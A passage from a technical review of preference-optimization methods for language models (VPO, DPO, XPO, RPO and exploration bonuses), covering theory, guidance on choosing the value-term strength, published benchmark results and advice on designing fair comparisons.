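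SpannerSampling needs extra samples instead of extra labels. It draws many pairs from the base model and requests labels only for those whose difference in features is new. The number of labels is of order d²R²/(β · min(ε, β)), where R is the range of rewards, and does not depend on C. The algorithm then fits a reward and obtains responses from the improved policy by rejection sampling, which means drawing from the base model and keeping each draw with a probability that depends on its estimated reward. Each response from the final policy can also take about C draws, so the extra sampling continues after training.

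Foster and colleagues also prove a hardness result that applies directly to VPO. An algorithm is proper if every response it sends for labeling comes from a policy in the class it trains. Online DPO, XPO and online VPO are all proper. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of satisfiability problems, no proper algorithm can keep both its number of labels and its running time polynomial in the worst case, even if the running time may grow polynomially with e^(1/β). In the proof, the reward parameters encode the solution to a hard satisfiability problem, and a policy almost always returns an uninformative response unless its parameters nearly solve that problem. Changing the training loss can't avoid this. XPO's assumption that each round finds the exact minimizer therefore leaves out the computation needed to find it, which can be substantial.

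This is a worst-case result for log-linear policies, and language models may be easier to train. Still, it suggests choosing informative responses after sampling instead of relying on the loss to produce them. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) provides some experimental support, finding that deliberately seeking varied responses at inference time was more efficient than random sampling for most model–task pairs tested. Asghari and colleagues likewise got their tenfold reduction in labels by choosing which pairs to label, although they also credit a small positive adjustment to each training signal.

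Generating text in steps may reduce the number of samples needed. For the earlier 100-token text, C is about 10³⁰, but the ratio for each token is 2. In Foster and colleagues' algorithm, the number of samples needed depends on the per-token ratio. The algorithm requires the best policy to be log-linear at every token, which can fail even when the policy is log-linear over whole responses.

### A decision guide

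A developer can estimate p by sampling responses from the base model and having them judged. If none of k samples on similar prompts is good, p is probably below 3/k. In the table, N is the number of relevant comparisons the developer has or can collect, and R is the range of rewards.

| Data | β and the base model | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | e^(R/β) is well below N | Plain DPO, because the KL penalty limits the damage from errors |
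| Fixed | β is smaller, and the comparisons include good responses | DPO with the pessimistic value term |
| Fixed | The comparisons include no good responses | Collect new comparisons, since neither sign can supply the missing information |
| New comparisons possible | e^(R/β) is well below N, or p is well above 1/(2N) | Plain online DPO |
| New comparisons possible | β is small and p is below 1/(2N), but drawing 1/p samples is affordable | Sample many responses and label the most informative pairs |
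| New comparisons possible | β is small and p is too low for sampling | The optimistic value term, with second responses from a fixed policy, but without assurance that training will find the optimum |
| New comparisons possible | p is below e^(−R/β) | Improve the base model or lower β, because the best policy at this β would rarely use the response |

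## Choosing the strength and testing whether it helps

A developer who uses the value term must choose its strength, α. The theorems give formulas for α, but these contain quantities that nobody can measure for a language model, so researchers have found values by trial and error. Their experiments do not establish how much the term improves on plain DPO. The models they trained date from 2022 to 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are useful for comparing training methods but not for judging current language models' abilities.

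### Why the formulas do not settle α

The main obstacle to setting α from the online theorem of Cen and colleagues is the reward bound C, because comparison data give no upper limit on it. If one response beats another in all of 100 comparisons, its reward lead could be 5, which would produce this result about half the time, or 50, which would produce it almost always. But α depends exponentially on C, so at β = 0.1, raising C from 1 to 2 divides α by about 163,000. The theorem also requires the number of features, which has no clear meaning when a neural network's features change during training.

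The formula for XPO is less sensitive, but still too sensitive to be practical. If V_max equals R_max, raising both from 1 to 5 divides the exploration weight by about 15,000. The formula also contains the coverability of the policy class, which nobody can compute for a large network, and a constant that Xie and colleagues leave unspecified.

In the offline setting, the sample size N is known, but the choice of α = √N in VPO's theorem gives only how α scales with N. In RPO's formula, the range of rewards can change α more than a thousandfold at the same sample size. For future work, Cen and colleagues list adaptive rules for α that need no prior information.

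### The strengths that researchers used

Published coefficients are hard to compare directly because the losses use different scales. They can be compared by α/N, the extra weight that the value term puts on each calibration response in the gradient. DPO's weight, w, starts at one half. The table assumes that the code averages the preference loss over comparisons.

| Experiment | Sign | Extra weight, α/N | Share of DPO's initial weight |
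|---|---|---|---|
| VPO, science questions | Pessimism | 1 | 200% |
| RPO, chat | Pessimism | 0.005 | 1% |
| VPO, summaries | Optimism | 0.1 or 0.01 at first, then falling | 20% or 2% at first |
| XPO, chat | Optimism | About 0.0001, then 0.00005, then 0 | About 0.02%, then 0.01%, then 0 |

The two optimistic experiments thus started with weights that differ by a factor of up to 1,000. The first row is also uncertain because Cen and colleagues do not state whether their code sums or averages the loss. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 10 and chose 1. With 3,000 comparisons, the theoretical value √N is about 55, so their choice is about 55 times smaller than the theoretical value if the code sums the loss and about 55 times larger if it averages.

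RPO's developers came closest to the theory. They used held-out data to select a coefficient, and chose 0.005 for both of their chat models. This corresponds to α = 300 for the model with about 60,000 comparisons, where √N is 245, and to α = 35 for the one with about 7,000, where √N is 84. The theoretical rate would have made the coefficient about three times as large on the smaller dataset as on the larger one.

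Li and colleagues suggest comparing the size of an optimistic bonus with the size of the main loss. For their own bonuses, performance was stable when the ratio of bonus to loss was between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². A larger ratio interfered with learning from the comparisons, and a smaller one gave the same results as training without a bonus.

This ratio is less suitable for VPO's logarithmic term. If a response has a log-probability of −200, XPO's first coefficient of 0.00001 gives a term of 0.002, about 0.3% of the initial DPO loss. Subtracting log π_ref makes the same term zero at the start of training without changing any gradient, so the ratio can change while training stays the same. Comparing α/N with w avoids this problem. A reasonable first search would include zero and values of α/N from 0.0001 to 0.1, each ten times the last.

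### Signs of a bad value

The summarization experiment shows the effect of a strong optimistic term. Cen and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The slightly larger PaLM 2-XS compared pairs of summaries during training. Cen and colleagues tested starting values of 0.1 and 0.01 for α, and each fell by a factor of about 70 over 5,000 steps.

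The win rate against the starting model rose at both α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, but it oscillated more than under online DPO, and most at α = 0.1. Cen and colleagues conjecture that the value term leads to more varied data, which delays learning at first. By step 5,000, VPO was ahead of online DPO in direct comparisons, and the larger α did better. This fits their explanation, but PaLM 2-XS was both the annotator and the judge, so some of the gain may come from learning that model's particular preferences. Oscillation is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that α is too large. If several runs with α = 0 oscillate as much, the value term is not the cause.

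In the offline setting, a falling likelihood of preferred responses is easy to measure and suggests that the pessimistic term is too weak. In the RPO experiments, the log-probability of preferred responses fell steadily under DPO and stayed notably higher with RPO's term. DPO often improves a model during such a fall, so the fall is not harmful in itself, but it matters when quality on held-out prompts falls too. If the pessimistic term is too strong, the policy mostly imitates the calibration responses, and its ability to rank held-out pairs stops improving.

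In online training, the same fall can mean that the optimistic term is too strong. Restricting the bonus to rejected responses reduces this risk, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it raised win rates under the KL penalty by 0.07 to 1.22 percentage points. Another warning is that the log-probability of calibration responses keeps falling, since the online loss has no lower limit. Xie and colleagues limited the log-ratio in their exploration term to between −500 and 500 for stability.

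The value term can also make no difference. The cause may be a small α, a poor calibration policy, or a large β, which leaves little to explore. In Li and Yan's counterexample, exploration fails at every α, so tuning it would not help. A result identical to DPO's suggests an error in the code. Li and colleagues included a baseline with the uncalibrated bonus, which is constant under the KL penalty, and its scores matched DPO's to the last digit. Checking that the term has a nonzero gradient takes a few minutes and can save a training run.

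### Simulated problems

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on two simulated problems, averaging the results over 50 runs of each. One had a single prompt and ten responses with random rewards between 0 and 1. The other had varying prompts, 50 responses and rewards linear in ten features. The reference policy also served as the calibration policy, and each round added five comparisons.

Online, a suitable α gave slightly higher regret than maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds but lower total regret in the long run. Offline, VPO had a smaller suboptimality gap at every dataset size shown. The gap shrank for both methods as the data grew.

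These simulations do not test whether VPO finds rare responses. In the ten-response problem, the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 3.9%, and β = 1 leaves little to explore. Cen and colleagues used β = 5 in the online linear problem and β = 1 elsewhere, to make the differences between methods easier to see.

### Fixed data

The main offline test used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Cen and colleagues paired each correct answer with three incorrect ones and trained Llama 2 Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Flan-T5-XL. They compared VPO with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each run lasted 3,000 steps, and they tested the model on 1,172 questions every 500 steps.

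VPO was more accurate than both baselines on all three models, and its advantage was larger on the larger models. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held up. This is the clearest published sign that VPO's pessimistic term keeps accuracy from declining during long training.

The cause is less clear, because the value term also trained the models to imitate correct answers, and the experiment had no baseline with supervised training alone. The models answered with a single letter, and the comparisons covered the incorrect options directly, so the test provides little evidence about long responses unlike any in the comparisons. A developer could also have stopped DPO before its decline by checking accuracy on validation questions, so the evaluation should compare the two methods' best checkpoints as well as their final ones.

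RPO's developers tested longer responses with Mistral- and Gemma-based models of about 7 billion parameters. One of their measures was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Test | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: RPO | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
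| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 17.27% | 21.01% | 13.69% | 13.85% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |

RPO was ahead in every row, but its AlpacaEval gains on Gemma were tiny. In direct comparisons on prompts like those in training, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time on Mistral and 54% on Gemma. Each comparison used 150 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. The configurations list a single random seed.

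They also tried a variant on Gemma that averages the supervised term over tokens. It solved 49.9% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, against 45.3% for DPO. There was no similar gain on ARC-Challenge, where it scored 49.8% against DPO's 50.0%, or on a standard set of basic Python tasks, where both methods scored 54.2%.

### Training with new comparisons

Cen and colleagues tested VPO on chat, starting from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned Mistral model. They divided about 61,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset into four parts, then trained on the first with DPO and on the other three with VPO, one per round. They compared the responses using PairRM, a small ranking model. They followed the procedure and hyperparameters of the *Self-Exploring Language Models* paper and took the DPO scores from it.

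Xie and colleagues compared XPO with their own DPO baseline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, each with new prompts and two responses per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for both experiments.

| Round | Zephyr: DPO | Zephyr: VPO | Llama 3: DPO | Llama 3: XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% | 23.27% | 22.14% |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 23.68% | 24.65% |
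| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% | 27.33% | 29.35% |

VPO's best length-controlled score was 22.53%, reached after the first round and 0.34 points above DPO's best. After the third round, VPO was 0.04 points behind DPO. With 805 prompts, the standard error of one such score is roughly 1.5 points, so both differences are negligible. Without length control, DPO led in rounds two and three. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of two-turn conversations, VPO finished at 7.61 and DPO at 7.46.

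The comparison also favored VPO slightly. Cen and colleagues trained VPO with two ranking procedures and reported the better checkpoint, while DPO was trained with only one. If two procedures are equally good and each result has noise with a standard deviation of one point, the better result is on average 0.56 points above the mean, which is more than VPO's lead. VPO was 2 points ahead after round one, so its faster start may be real, but confirming that would require repeated runs.

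XPO's lead of 2.02 points is larger, and XPO also led on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, by 27.2 to 24.9. On GSM8K, DPO scored 72.9%, slightly below the starting model, while XPO scored 76.0%. Xie and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and caution that changing the random seed can move chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either lead.

The schedule for the exploration coefficient makes it harder to tell what caused XPO's lead over DPO. The coefficient was highest in round one, where XPO did worse than DPO, and zero in round three, where XPO's lead was largest. Exploration could still explain the lead, because earlier rounds affect which responses the policy produces later, but so could random variation. The experiment also drew both responses from the current policy, so it did not test drawing the second response from the reference policy, which XPO's theorem depends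 on.

### A separate comparison

Li and colleagues compared four exploratory methods with DPO in the same setup. They trained Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model choosing the preferred responses. The table shows win rates against the starting models on held-out prompts, all under the KL penalty. The last three rows show versions of their method, the general exploratory bonus.

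| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| General bonus, −π | 81.00% | 74.34% |
| General bonus, 1/π | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| General bonus, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71% | 74.98% |

None of the three earlier methods, VPO, SELM and XPO, consistently improved on DPO. VPO's win rate was 0.15 points higher than DPO's on Mistral and 1.50 points lower on Llama 3. SELM and XPO each had a higher win rate than DPO on one model and a lower one on the other. VPO's average reward was lower than DPO's on both models.

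Li and colleagues repeated the runs for DPO and their own method five times, but did not repeat those for VPO, SELM or XPO. DPO's standard deviation was 1.32 points on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama 3. If VPO varies about as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of around 1.6 points, so the results do not show whether VPO is better or worse than DPO.

The repeated runs support the new bonuses more strongly. On Mistral, the bonuses averaged 79.6% to 80.6%, against 77.5% for DPO, and on Llama 3 they averaged 73.9% to 74.6%, against 72.9%. Five of the six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. But Li and colleagues chose the best of several bonus weights for each version. If they made that choice on the test prompts, part of the lead comes from selection, because the best of five equally good settings scores on average 1.16 standard deviations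 above their mean by chance.

The bonuses helped less consistently on other tasks. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama 3, the three versions scored 28.27%, 26.10% and 24.90%, against 25.72% for DPO. Diversity hardly changed, with the share of distinct four-word sequences at 84.2% for DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% for the new bonuses. The sampled responses did include more to which the reference model assigns low probability, which is closer to what an exploration bonus should achieve.

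### Problems with rare correct answers

Chat prompts usually have many acceptable answers, so they may be poor tests of whether exploration helps. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues used math problems and removed those that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000. A program checked the answers, so no reward model's preferences affected the result. They measured whether at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

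| Test | DPO | General exploratory bonus, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

These gains are larger than those on chat, which is consistent with exploration mattering most when good responses are rare. But the filter was mild, since a problem the model solves 30% of the time still has a 49% chance of passing it. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so five percentage points equal 1.5 problems. The experiment did not include VPO, and the new bonuses use functions of the response's probability other than its logarithm. The bonus weights ranged from 0.000005 to 50 across the three versions, so a weight that works for one formula doesn't indicate what weight another needs.

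Li and colleagues also simulated 1,000 responses, with the best one in a region that the reference policy rarely samples. After 5,000 rounds of 32 comparisons each, DPO had settled on a worse response, while all three bonuses had found the best one. The simulation shows that such bonuses can solve the problem they are meant for when every response has its own adjustable score, but a language model doesn't have a separate score for each response.

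### A fair test

A convincing test of VPO would start with a control run at α = 0, using the same code, prompts and rule for drawing responses. If the VPO run draws its second responses from the reference policy, the control must too, or the runs will differ in two ways. A third run with the sign of the value term reversed would also help, because if pessimism does as well as optimism in online training, the benefit probably comes from regularization rather than exploration. In offline training, a run with supervised training alone would measure the effect of imitation.

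Methods that use the same number of prompts can generate very different numbers of responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its method, DENPO, with XPO at 20,000 prompts per round. XPO generated 16 responses per prompt, half from the current policy and half from the reference, or 960,000 over three rounds. One version of DENPO scored higher on all four measures after two rounds and 320,000 responses. Counting only prompts would hide most of that difference, so a fair test should fix the number of labels and report generated responses, tokens and computing time.

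Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. If VPO gets five values of α, DPO should get five settings of β or the learning rate. Researchers should choose among these settings on validation prompts and use the test prompts only once.

Most published comparisons give too little weight to the number of seeds. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% level requires about 20 runs per method. A two-point difference requires about six. Some setups are far noisier. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random and active selection of training pairs in online DPO, using three seeds for each. In one setting, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model averaged a 73.7% win rate under random selection, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Three runs at 96%, 96% and 29% would give these figures. Researchers should report the result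 for every seed, because readers may not be able to tell from an average that one run collapsed.

The judge should be a different model from the one that labels the training pairs, preferably one trained on different data. The choice of judge can reverse a result. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, active selection did much better than random selection in the setting just described, at 96.5%, but with another judge the same Llama model did better under random selection, by 77.1% to 72.7%. Human ratings of a sample, or tasks with checkable answers, would show whether a higher score reflects better responses.

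Finally, the test should measure the problem each sign is supposed to solve. For pessimism, researchers can plot quality on held-out prompts against the KL divergence from the reference policy at many checkpoints, along with the log-probability of preferred responses. If the term helps, quality should decline later in training or not at all. For optimism, they can count the prompts on which training finds a good response that the reference model almost never produces, and how many labels this takes. Counting distinct words is not enough, because a policy can produce more varied text without producing better responses.

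The theory also predicts that the benefit will appear at small β and on prompts whose good responses are rare but not too rare to sample. Running the test at several values of β, with prompts grouped by how often the reference model succeeds, would check this. A gain of the same size in every group would suggest another cause.
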